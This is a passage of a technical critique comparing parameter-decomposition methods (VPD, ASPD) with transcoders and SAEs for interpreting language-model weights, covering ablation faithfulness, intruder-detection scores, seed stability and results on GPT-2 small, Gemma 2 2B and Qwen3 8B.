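Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that all 150 subcomponents in the larger set probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have removed them. Their own argument about noise gives a reason to doubt this, because the adversary in this search had only one prompt to attack and so could exploit the kind of accidental interference that they want to exclude elsewhere. Some of the 150 may be there only because of that interference. The six are clearly too few for a full account, but the right number could be well below 150. Repeating the search with the same masks across many similar sentences would help narrow down the number.

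Bushnaq and colleagues expect that many published circuits would fail in the same way, because most searches for the smallest part of a network that can perform a task only check that the selected part works by itself.

### What the same test would mean for a transcoder

A transcoder automatically passes both tests if researchers apply them to its inactive latents. These latents have zero activation, so removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. The result is not evidence about the original MLP, which doesn't contain the latents. With VPD, removing a subcomponent changes the weights that the model uses.

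Researchers who use transcoders to study circuits often add an error term, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output on a given token. This makes the sum exact, much as $\Delta^l$ does in parameter decomposition. But the error term is different on every token, while $\Delta^l$ is one fixed matrix per weight matrix. VPD's training also requires the model to work without $\Delta^l$, whereas leaving out the error term causes a transcoder's CE degradation.

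A closer equivalent would be to switch on latents that should be off. For each latent below its threshold, researchers could calculate how strongly it would fire without the threshold, multiply this by a mask between 0 and 1, and add the result to the output. They could also switch on latents that were active on other tokens. A dictionary with many narrow latents for the same content would probably do badly because, as with the 20 narrow subcomponents, several would add nearly the same answer to the output at once.

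This test would be somewhat unfair to transcoders. Their thresholds suppress weak responses caused by overlapping directions, and transcoders are never trained with those thresholds partly removed. The original model's neurons might also fail the test, since an MLP depends on its nonlinearity to keep some neurons inactive. A bad result would show that the latents are not removable parts in VPD's sense, but it wouldn't prove that they misdescribe what the MLP computes.

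Searching for small circuits would be a fairer test. A researcher would choose a few active latents that seem to explain a prediction and switch off the other active ones, then let an adversary switch any combination of those back on, up to their real strength on that prompt. Every latent would stay within its normal range, and the procedure would be the same for both families. Comparing a transcoder and VPD this way on the sentence about the princess would require little more than the models that Bushnaq and colleagues have already trained.

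No one appears to have published either test for a transcoder. Faithfulness under ablation has therefore apparently been measured for only one family, so VPD's results can't show that it does better than transcoders on this measure. The nearest evidence is that end-to-end transcoders have large losses under a replacement protocol they weren't trained under, but that experiment changes the inputs to the latents, not which latents are on.

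Cao and colleagues provide indirect evidence from training. They added two of VPD's objectives to their PD Transcoder: the requirement that the components add up to the original matrix, and the loss under ablation. This generally worsened its results on many of their measures, and the effect of these objectives on VPD itself was mixed, so they left both objectives out of ASPD. ASPD switches each component fully on or off and is trained to reproduce the matrix's output only in that condition, which corresponds to the weaker demand.

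This suggests that making components robust to ablation may worsen results on other measures. But none of their measures tests whether the output stays the same when unneeded components are removed in arbitrary ways, which is what the ablation loss is meant to ensure. A PD Transcoder would be a convenient model for such a test because VPD's masks would apply to its single-matrix latents almost unchanged.

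## How interpretable the units are on the 67-million-parameter model

A decomposition can reproduce a model's predictions and hold up under ablation even if nobody can work out what its units do. To compare how understandable the units are, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a test called intruder detection on VPD subcomponents and on PLT and CLT latents from the same model. Cao and colleagues used intruder detection on larger models.

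### How intruder detection works

Researchers have usually measured the interpretability of a latent by asking a language model to describe it in words, then checking how well the description predicts when the latent fires. A low score can then come from a bad description of a perfectly clear latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the description. They adapted a task from 2009 in which people looked for the word that didn't belong in a list. For each latent, the procedure is as follows:

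1. Run the model on a large amount of text, collect excerpts on which the latent fires, and sort them into ten equal groups (deciles) from weakest to strongest activation.
2. Choose one decile at random and take four excerpts of 32 tokens from it. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires.
3. Add an intruder, an excerpt on which other latents fire but this one doesn't. Mark about as many tokens in it, chosen at random.
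4. Ask a language model which of the five excerpts is the intruder, and repeat with new excerpts.

The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles. Random guessing gives 20%. Bushnaq and colleagues also chose intruders with activation densities similar to those of the other examples, because the judge might otherwise find the intruder just by its number of marked tokens.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 SAE latents from a language model with 135 million parameters, and were right 65% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the intruder, they recognised it about 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84 but were mostly lower. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time. A score therefore means little unless the judge is known, but comparing two methods with the same capable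 judge is reasonable.

A high score shows that the excerpts on which a unit fires have something recognisable in common, but not what the unit does there. For example, a subcomponent could fire on the names of months and mainly affect whether the model predicts a comma. Even a unit's firing pattern may be harder to predict than a good score suggests. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier attempt to have a language model predict latent activations from descriptions and then run a model with the predicted values. The results were mostly negative.

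The score also doesn't measure whether the units are redundant. Ten latents that fire on "Monday" in ten slightly different contexts could all score 100%. The CLT's latents in the Boolean network could also score 100%, because each responded to a clearly defined combination of inputs, but the circuit they formed was wrong.

### Scores for VPD and the transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues present the scores in a bar chart and describe the ranking in words. VPD does much worse when every importance above zero counts as active than when only importances above 0.1 count. With the 0.1 threshold, its subcomponents are competitive with the latents of PLTs and CLTs trained layer by layer, and more coherent than the latents of those trained end to end.

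The chart's 95% bootstrap intervals show how much the average would vary with a different sample of scores. They don't cover differences between judges or between training runs of the same method. "Competitive" is a weaker claim than equal or better, and elsewhere in the paper Bushnaq and colleagues call VPD's interpretability comparable to that of the transcoders.

The result for end-to-end transcoders is more interesting because they beat VPD on CE degradation under matched conditions. Their latents can compensate for the errors of other layers, which might make the latents fire in less coherent sets of contexts. Layerwise transcoders have clearer latents but lost the main reconstruction comparison. Neither kind of transcoder beat VPD on both measures, which is a better argument for VPD than its intruder scores alone. This argument depends on the 0.1 threshold and on transcoders trained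 on far less text than VPD.

### Whether the 0.1 threshold is fair

A threshold on importance can raise the score a lot without changing the decomposition. Suppose that, of the tokens on which a subcomponent's importance is above zero, 60% have values below 0.1 and nothing in common. On the rest, the judge finds the intruder 90% of the time. With the sampling that Paulo and Belrose use, the lowest six deciles would score 20% and the top four would score 90%, averaging 48%. Discarding importances below 0.1 would raise the score to 90%.

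Bushnaq and colleagues defend the threshold by pointing out that the discarded importances hardly affect reconstruction. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 increases the model's loss by only 0.01.

This is a good reason to call the weak importances noise, at least on average. The weakly important subcomponents could still matter on a few tokens without changing the average loss much. The loss also comes from removing all of them at once, so it would miss contributions that cancel each other.

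Even with this defence, it is unclear whether VPD and the transcoders were compared on equal terms. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a threshold for VPD but no corresponding filter for the transcoders. BatchTopK already removes some of the transcoders' weak activations. VPD's importance network doesn't fix the number of active units, so some filtering of its output seems fair.

Activations that survive BatchTopK still range from weak to strong, and the weaker ones could lower a transcoder's score. In the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose tested, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest decile than in the weakest. In another version of their test, all five excerpts activated the same latent, but one came from a different decile. When four came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. So a judge can often tell weak activations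 of a latent from strong ones.

A fairer comparison would raise each transcoder's threshold until its loss also increased by 0.01, then repeat the intruder test. The transcoders would probably gain less than VPD did, because the clearest latents that Paulo and Belrose studied still scored above 75% in the weaker deciles. But even a modest gain could matter, because the VPD result is only competitive.

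The VPD paper also uses different cutoffs for different purposes. The L0 of 205 counts all importances above zero, while the cutoff is 0.01 for clustering subcomponents and 0.1 for automatic labels. The published L0 and the better intruder scores therefore describe different sets of active subcomponents. Using 0.1 everywhere would be more consistent and would help VPD by lowering its L0 while barely worsening reconstruction.

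### Two meanings of "active"

A transcoder latent has one activation, which determines both when it counts as active and how much it adds to the output. For a subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues use two separate quantities. One is the causal importance. The other is the subcomponent activation,

$$a_c^l=\lVert\vec U_c^{\,l}\rVert\,(\vec V_c^{\,l})^{\top}x^l,$$

where $x^l$ is the input to matrix $l$. This is the dot product of the input with the read direction, multiplied by the length of the write vector. The multiplication is necessary because training doesn't fix the length of either vector, so the dot products of two subcomponents would not be comparable by themselves.

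Suppose a subcomponent reads a direction that represents royalty. Its activation could be high whenever "princess" appears, but its importance would be high only where this information affects a prediction. If the researchers selected examples by activation, the judge would see many unrelated sentences about princesses. Selecting by importance might leave only sentences where a pronoun soon follows. A subcomponent can also have high activation but near-zero importance because later parts of the model suppress its effect.

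The intruder test uses importances, which fits VPD's purpose of finding the parts that a model needs. Activations would also include a lot of interference from unrelated inputs.

However, the importance network sees the whole text, while a transcoder's encoder sees only one token. Some of VPD's coherence may therefore come from how the importance network selects contexts, and the subcomponents themselves could be less specific. Bushnaq and colleagues observe that subcomponents tend to be active on coherent kinds of input whether activity is measured by importance or by subcomponent activation, but this is an impression from browsing examples. Intruder scores based on the strongest subcomponent activations would test whether the subcomponents themselves are coherent.

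Using importances can also make VPD look worse. Importance has no sign, but a subcomponent's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs sometimes correspond to different roles. Four examples could then mix two clear patterns and look incoherent. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about this in their automatic labelling prompt and give the labelling model both importance and activation.

### Attention matrices

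Of the 24 matrices that VPD decomposes, 16 are attention matrices, while PLTs and CLTs have no latents for attention. In the model's second layer, the attention matrices contain 386 of the 848 subcomponents with a mean importance above one in a million. Bushnaq and colleagues count covering attention among their main results because transcoders and SAEs have struggled with it.

An attention block uses a query matrix to turn the current token's activations into one vector and a key matrix to turn each earlier token's activations into another. The dot product of the two vectors determines how much information moves from the earlier token to the current one. The block does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, of which this model has six per layer. Once both matrices consist of subcomponents, the score for head $h$ is a sum over pairs:

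$$Z^h_{t,t'}=\sum_{c,c'}\big(\vec V_{Q,c}^{\top}x_t\big)\,\big((\vec U_{Q,c}^{h})^{\top}R_\tau\,\vec U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,\big(\vec V_{K,c'}^{\top}x_{t'}\big).$$

The first factor is how strongly query subcomponent $c$ responds to the current token, and the last is how strongly key subcomponent $c'$ responds to the earlier token. The middle factor measures how well the two subcomponents' write directions match after a rotation $R_\tau$ that depends on the distance between the tokens.

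For example, one query subcomponent in the second layer is active on forms of the verb "to be". It interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, one active on "it" and the other on words such as "there" and "it" that often come before this verb. The query subcomponent and the first key subcomponent together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be".

A judge in the intruder test would easily spot the intruder for this query subcomponent, because its examples all contain similar verbs. But the judge couldn't tell from those examples that the subcomponent's main function is to find a particular kind of word earlier in the sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues had to study its interactions with the key subcomponents to learn that.

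A unit with a simple rule can also get a low score. Two other query subcomponents in this layer tend to be active on tokens that come right after the first token of a text. The automatic labels did not capture this pattern, although the labeling prompt contained 30 examples of up to 41 tokens each. A judge given only a few short excerpts could easily miss it too.

Most query and key subcomponents in this layer have weights in all six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence that the heads work together, because nonzero weights don't show what a head computes. If the heads do work together, studying them one at a time would give a fragmented picture.

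The description of the intruder test doesn't restrict VPD to its MLP subcomponents. If the scores include attention subcomponents, they partly compare different kinds of computation. Separate scores for the eight MLP matrices would remove this problem, and the attention scores would still be useful on their own.

### The random-network control

An interpretability score should be lower for a network that has learned nothing than for a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on the residual streams of several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar magnitude. As a further control, they gave the trained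 model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

In fuzzing, a language model describes a latent from examples, then judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens in other examples. In the largest model tested, SAEs from trained and random networks had similar fuzzing scores, while the control with random token vectors scored close to chance.

The structure of language probably explains much of this. Individual words are sparse and meaningful before any network processes them, and random weights can preserve that structure. Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract features, but the fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference.

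Intruder detection should have the same weakness. If a latent fires only on "it", the intruder is easy to spot among four excerpts with "it" marked, whether or not the network has learned anything. The key subcomponent for "it" would also pass this test easily, and only its role in the attention circuit shows that it does more than recognise a word.

The problem may be smaller for models the size of the VPD model. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low scores, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as size increased. They also cite earlier work in which such scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. But none of these experiments used intruder detection or transcoders.

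No one appears to have published this control for VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues report intruder scores only for units from the trained model, so nobody knows how much of any method's score comes from the text. The control would be straightforward, because VPD is optimized to reproduce a network's outputs, whether or not they are good predictions. Random weights as large as the trained ones would work better than the model's weights before training, because an untrained model usually gives nearly the same prediction everywhere, and VPD could then mark almost everything as unneeded.

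VPD might do well on this control if a random network uses far more subcomponents per token, since the higher L0 would distinguish it from the trained network even if the examples looked coherent. But SPD's results on the residual MLPs suggest that parameter decomposition can return one piece per sparse input regardless of what the network computes. Running VPD, PLTs and CLTs on the same randomised model would show which depends most on the structure of the text.

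## Whether the units change with dictionary size and random seed

Two runs of the same method could each return interpretable units but divide the network differently. If a method finds parts that the network really has, adding capacity or changing the random seed should not change the units much. Bushnaq and colleagues varied both for VPD and for transcoders on the 67-million-parameter model.

### Alive units at different capacities

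The researchers trained VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition and counted how many were alive afterwards, defined here as active at least once per million tokens. All four runs ended with about 6,500 to 7,000 alive subcomponents, which is roughly a third of those available in the smallest run and a little over 4% in the largest. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same.

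PLTs and CLTs with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting and argue that VPD avoids it because its unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination.

The transcoder result partly follows from the training objective. A transcoder's usual loss doesn't discourage using more latents, and a latent that fires on only a few tokens can still reduce the error. The definition of alive is also lenient, because it counts a latent that fires once the same as one that fires hundreds of times. With 16 active latents per token, a million tokens give 32,000 latents an average of about 500 activations each. An effective number that weights latents by their use, like the one Bereska and colleagues calculated for SAEs, would show how much of the growth consists of rare latents.

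The experiment also never tested VPD with too few subcomponents, since even the smallest run had almost three times as many as it used. Transcoders might level off too, at sizes beyond 32,000.

Bushnaq and colleagues report seeing the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, despite trying many settings. These models include toy models with known mechanisms and a small language model trained on simple stories. However, the only language-model counts they show come from the 67-million-parameter model. The SPD results on the toy model of superposition fit the pattern, since SPD left most of its available subcomponents unused.

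### Two counts for the same run

The run at standard capacity is the main decomposition. The VPD paper elsewhere gives it 9,972 alive subcomponents, meaning those with a mean causal importance above one in a million.

The two definitions don't explain the gap by themselves. Because an importance can't exceed 1, a subcomponent with a mean importance above one in a million must have a nonzero importance on more than one token per million, on average. If any importance above zero counted as active, nearly all of the 9,972 subcomponents would also be alive in the capacity experiment, but the published count is about 3,000 lower.

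The most likely explanation is that the capacity experiment used a higher cutoff for activity, such as the 0.1 from the intruder test. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.05 on one token in a thousand has a mean importance of 50 in a million but would never pass a cutoff of 0.1. The paper doesn't give the cutoff or explain the difference.

In their advice on training, Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to identify dead subcomponents by mean importance, because activation counts can include many tiny, meaningless activations. They say mean importances usually show a sharp gap between alive and dead subcomponents. Reporting mean importances for all four runs would show whether the count of alive subcomponents is still flat under the measure they prefer.

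A dead subcomponent in VPD can still hold part of a weight matrix. In the second layer's query matrix, only 15 of 512 subcomponents are alive by the mean-importance definition. Each has rank one, so unless the 768 by 768 matrix has rank 15 or less, the rest of it must be in subcomponents that the model rarely uses or in the small remainder. The flat count therefore measures how many subcomponents the model regularly uses, which can be fewer than the number that hold its weights.

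### Whether larger transcoders split old latents

A larger dictionary could also use its extra latents for new features. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the output vectors of alive units in dictionaries of different sizes. They used decoder vectors for transcoders and the write directions of the second MLP matrix for VPD. Two units matched if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and several matches for one unit in another dictionary were a sign of splitting.

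In the smaller PLT, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger PLT. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the half-size VPD run had more than one match in the run with four times the standard capacity. Cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7 gave qualitatively similar results.

The PLT figure is good evidence of splitting, because random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a similarity of 0.5. It doesn't show that all the extra latents are splits. The larger PLT may also contain features that the smaller one lacks, and two latents can write in similar directions for different reasons. For example, they may respond to unrelated contexts that both make "her" more likely.

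The VPD figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether each subcomponent has exactly one counterpart in the larger run, as the researchers' conclusion requires, or whether many have none. Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD's similarity across sizes as low. Even between runs of the same size, a write vector's best match has an average similarity of only 0.48, which is below the cutoff. The share of subcomponents with exactly one match would show whether they correspond one to one.

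Reversing the signs of both vectors in a subcomponent leaves its matrix unchanged, so two runs can find the same subcomponent with opposite write vectors. The researchers' test would also miss these matches unless they ignored the sign.

### Agreement between random seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD and four kinds of transcoder with five random seeds each. The transcoders had about 4,000 latents, with an average of 16 active per token. The researchers compared the runs using the direction score from the toy models (mean max cosine similarity), with a second run in place of the true features.

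| Method and training loss | What is compared | Mean max cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| PLT, layer by layer | Latents | 0.81 |
| CLT, layer by layer | Latents | 0.61 |
| PLT, end to end, one MLP replaced at a time | Latents | 0.44 |
| CLT, end to end, clean inputs | Latents | 0.35 |
| VPD | Read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD | Write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD | Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD | Clustered components | 0.32 |
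| VPD before training | Read or write vectors | 0.13 |
| VPD before training | Whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

VPD's results are far more consistent between runs than chance would predict, and its separate vectors are slightly more consistent than the latents of end-to-end transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders trained with their usual loss are much more consistent.

The score for whole subcomponents is lower partly because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read vectors times the similarity of their write vectors. A PLT latent with a similarity of 0.81 for both its encoder and its decoder would score about 0.65 on the same scale, so the layerwise PLT would probably still score much higher.

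For PLTs, changing the loss lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.44, although the architecture, dictionary size and sparsity stayed the same. This is probably because a layerwise loss specifies the activations the latents must add up to, while many different internal solutions can do well on a loss on the final output. VPD's low consistency may therefore come more from its objective than from decomposing weights. Bushnaq and colleagues list only one run of their VPD variant with an added loss on hidden activations. Running it with several seeds would show whether that loss makes VPD more consistent.

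Some disagreement between seeds is harmless. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional input and always needs both dimensions. Any two independent read directions, paired with suitable write directions, add up to the same matrix, so two runs could return different pairs and both be correct. Clustering the pairs into whole parameter components before comparing runs should remove this kind of disagreement. But clustering only raised the score from 0.28 to 0.32, so either most of the disagreement has another cause or the clustering varies between runs.

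Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much consistency should matter. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. Consistency isn't sufficient, since singular value decomposition returns essentially the same pieces every time but isn't designed to find mechanisms. VPD seems to produce a similar number of subcomponents across capacities, but if many decompositions are equally faithful, this doesn't show that there is one correct set. Runs with different seeds also only partly agree on which subcomponents they produce.

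### Seed stability in SAEs

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAE training runs were robust across two seeds for various layers and sparsity settings. Later tests with TopK rules found much less agreement between seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of independently trained SAEs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Agreement between seeds fell with larger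 dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training.

The VPD paper doesn't report a comparable share, but its scores imply an upper limit. If both vectors of a subcomponent have a similarity of at least 0.7, the subcomponent's overall similarity is at least 0.49. Since the average overall similarity is 0.28, at most about 58% of subcomponents can meet this standard, and the true share is probably much lower. VPD therefore has no demonstrated advantage in stability over SAEs. The higher figure for PLTs comes from a small dictionary on a small model, so it doesn't show that transcoders are generally more stable than SAEs.

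Much of the instability in SAEs may involve latents that matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% had one in at most 5%. Removing latents from the second, unstable group did much less damage than removing latents from the first, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their firing less often.

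The unstable latents lay in a lower-dimensional region that was similar in every run, although their directions within it differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The same analysis of VPD subcomponents would show whether different seeds produce different mechanisms or only different divisions of shared subspaces into rank-one pieces.

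Measuring stability can also reveal a failure that interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but latents could still get high interpretability scores. A low share of stable latents therefore counts against a dictionary even when its latents are easy to describe. But a high share can come with less accurate reconstruction, as it did for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on total activation. They had 81% stable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately than the TopK SAEs at about the same sparsity.

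### What could keep VPD's count constant

If the network has a limited number of mechanisms and VPD finds them, the count should stay flat. SPD usually returned the right number in the toy models, where that number is known. But VPD's settings also affect the count. Under its importance penalty, a weak or rare subcomponent is worth keeping only if it improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that too weak a frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 therefore depends on these settings as well as on the network.

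The importance and frequency penalties don't directly depend on the number of alive subcomponents. Splitting a subcomponent between contexts leaves the importance penalty unchanged and lowers the frequency penalty, yet the number of alive subcomponents in VPD stays flat. This fits the researchers' view that the ablation losses prevent splitting.

VPD might also leave capacity unused because dead subcomponents can't recover. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents by training them to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Cao and colleagues used a loss of this kind for ASPD and the PD Transcoder but list none for VPD, and the original VPD loss doesn't include one. If the baseline transcoders were trained with one, it would have helped them use more of their dictionaries.

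The number of surviving subcomponents could be flat because every run gets stuck in a similar way. A few subcomponents could come to account for most of a matrix early in training, after which the others can't recover, even if a finer decomposition would have a lower loss. Subcomponents dying at a fixed rate wouldn't explain the flat count, because the largest VPD run would then have kept about 54,000 of them.

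Repeating the capacity experiment at several penalty strengths, and restarting dead subcomponents partway through some runs, would help separate these explanations. If the network determines the number of live subcomponents, that number should be stable over a range of penalty strengths and return to its old level after a restart. If the penalties determine it, it should change steadily with their strength. If the restarted subcomponents stay alive and lower the total loss, the original runs were stuck at a worse solution.

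## Results on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B

The largest decomposition Bushnaq and colleagues had published was of the 67-million-parameter model, but when they announced VPD they wrote that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues at the University of Florida tried VPD on single matrices from three larger models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. On Gemma and Qwen, a judge could find almost no pattern in when VPD's subcomponents were active. ASPD, the method Cao and colleagues developed, did much better on all three models.

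### How ASPD ties weights to activations

As in VPD, each ASPD component is a rank-one matrix with a read direction $v_c$ and a write direction $u_c$. A matrix $W$ turns its input $x_t$ at token $t$ into the output $y_t=Wx_t$, which the components reconstruct as

$$\hat y_t=\sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^{\top}x_t)\,u_c .$$

The methods differ in how they set the gate $g_{t,c}$. Cao and colleagues argue that activations can narrow down the many possible splits, because they show what information is present when the model uses a component. Ideally, training would measure how every component affects every activation feature and favour components that affect few features. With 36,864 components and as many features, this would require measuring 1.36 billion pairs at each training step.

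ASPD avoids this by giving each component its own latent. An SAE-style encoder reads the residual stream, and each latent helps reconstruct the residual stream through a decoder vector. The latent also controls its component, which is on exactly when the latent is active. If latent 500 responds to the names of months, component 500 is on at those tokens, and $u_{500}$ and $v_{500}$ describe what the matrix does there. The gate is either 0 or 1, so how strongly the latent fires doesn't affect the strength of the component.

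With $r_t$ for the residual stream and $\hat r_t$ for its reconstruction, training minimises two errors, both scaled by the variance of their targets:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert_2^2+\lVert r_t-\hat r_t\rVert_2^2 .$$

BatchTopK sets the sparsity. Unlike VPD's main losses, the error in $y_t$ is a local loss, because it is measured at the output of the matrix under study.

PD Transcoder drops the residual-stream error and also uses each encoder vector as the read direction. It imitates a single matrix rather than a whole MLP, so its scores don't show how well PLTs or CLTs would perform on these models.

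Neither method requires its components to add up to $W$. Suppose a matrix copies its input, and two components have nearly the same read and write direction $v$ of length 1. Each can reconstruct an input along $v$ by itself, so training may use them on different tokens. Subtracting one from the weights removes the signal along $v$. Subtracting both removes it twice, so the edited matrix turns an input along $v$ into roughly its negative. The pieces of a VPD decomposition can't add up to twice the matrix, because VPD includes the remainder in the sum.

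### The matrices and the training runs

Cao and colleagues decomposed the first MLP matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 small into 24,576 components. They used 36,864 components each for the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen3 8B. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens with a target L0 of 32. They included a fourth method, VPD with the local loss added, to test whether VPD's trouble comes from a lack of direct feedback at the matrix.

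This design changes the model and the type of matrix together. VPD did far worse on Gemma than on GPT-2 small, and the cause could be the model's size or something about second MLP matrices. Distance from the output seems an unlikely cause by itself, because 11 layers follow the chosen layer in GPT-2 small and 12 follow the one in Gemma. Decomposing the same type of matrix in all three models would have separated the effect of model size from that of matrix type.

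Cao and colleagues also do not report reconstruction quality for any method, either as CE degradation or as error in $\hat y_t$, so a method could have scored well on their other measures while reproducing less of what the matrix does.

### Interpretability and overlap

For the intruder test, Llama 3.3 70B judged 200 components per method, with ten trials each and a chance score of 0.20. To measure redundancy, Cao and colleagues listed the distinct tokens on which each component fired at least twice. For each pair of components, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list. This overlap ranges from 0, when the lists share no tokens, to 1, when they are identical.

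| Method | GPT-2 small: intruder score | Overlap | Gemma 2 2B: intruder score | Overlap | Qwen3 8B: intruder score | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The 95% intervals for the intruder scores extend 0.02 to 0.04 on either side, so the gap between VPD and ASPD is far too large to be due to the choice of components. The intervals don't cover differences between training runs, and the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

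ASPD's intruder score is weaker evidence about weights than it seems, because the test uses only the contexts in which a component is on, and the encoder alone determines those contexts. The gate is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the local loss can't train the encoder through it without a workaround, which the paper doesn't describe. If there is none, the encoder is an SAE on the residual stream, and the intruder test would give the same score for any matrix that reads or writes there. The comparison between PD Transcoder and VPD is more informative about the two families, because PD Transcoder's components fire according to the input of the matrix itself.

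PD Transcoder scored low on Gemma, where Cao and colleagues found that most of its components were nearly dead and fired on a few unrelated tokens. They suspect that an encoder placed inside a block, such as between the two MLP matrices, receives too little information, which is why ASPD's encoder reads the residual stream. But the input of Qwen's attention output matrix is also inside a block, and PD Transcoder scored 0.60 there, slightly above ASPD. The explanation might still hold for MLPs, but one matrix of each type isn't enough to tell.

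On Gemma, VPD has an overlap of 0.44 even though the measure covers only components that fire on at most one token in a thousand, so many of its subcomponents must fire on nearly the same small set of tokens. This isn't necessarily a fault in VPD, because the subcomponents of one mechanism should fire together, as SPD's did for the output matrices of the residual MLPs. Cao and colleagues scored subcomponents without clustering them. Clustering could remove much of the overlap, but the lack of it wouldn't explain an intruder score at chance, since subcomponents that fire together in a recognisable context should each pass the test.

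The sampling probably lowered VPD's intruder score, because a component needed only five active examples in 3.28 million tokens to enter the test. VPD typically leaves most of its capacity unused, and a subcomponent that is never needed can still get a tiny importance on five unrelated tokens. Cao and colleagues excluded very rare components when they measured overlap, but not in the intruder test. Excluding them there too would have helped VPD and, on Gemma, PD Transcoder.

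The intruder came from a component whose firing rate was within five percentage points of the tested component's. This is a loose match, since an average component fires on about one token in a thousand. The procedure as described also doesn't require the tested component to be inactive on the intruder. If both components fire on many of the same tokens, as VPD's components did on Gemma, some trials may have had no correct answer.

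### Whether the tests were fair to VPD

Cao and colleagues anticipated several objections and repeated the intruder test with importance cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues had used the 0.1 cutoff.

| Method | Importance that counts as active | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD | Above 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| VPD | Above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
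| VPD with local loss | Above 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD with local loss | Above 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss | Above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| PD Transcoder | No cutoff | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

With the 0.1 cutoff, VPD is level with PD Transcoder on GPT-2 small. VPD was also competitive with layerwise transcoders on the 67-million-parameter model under the same cutoff, so two groups with opposite interests found much the same thing on small models. On Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, the cutoff hardly helps VPD without the local loss. But with the local loss, VPD beats PD Transcoder on Gemma by 0.38 to 0.29, and its overlap falls to 0.04.

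Cao and colleagues conclude that VPD could not produce interpretable components on the larger models, with or without the local loss. This conclusion is too strong for Gemma, unless PD Transcoder also failed there. On Qwen, 0.34 is well above chance but still far below 0.60.

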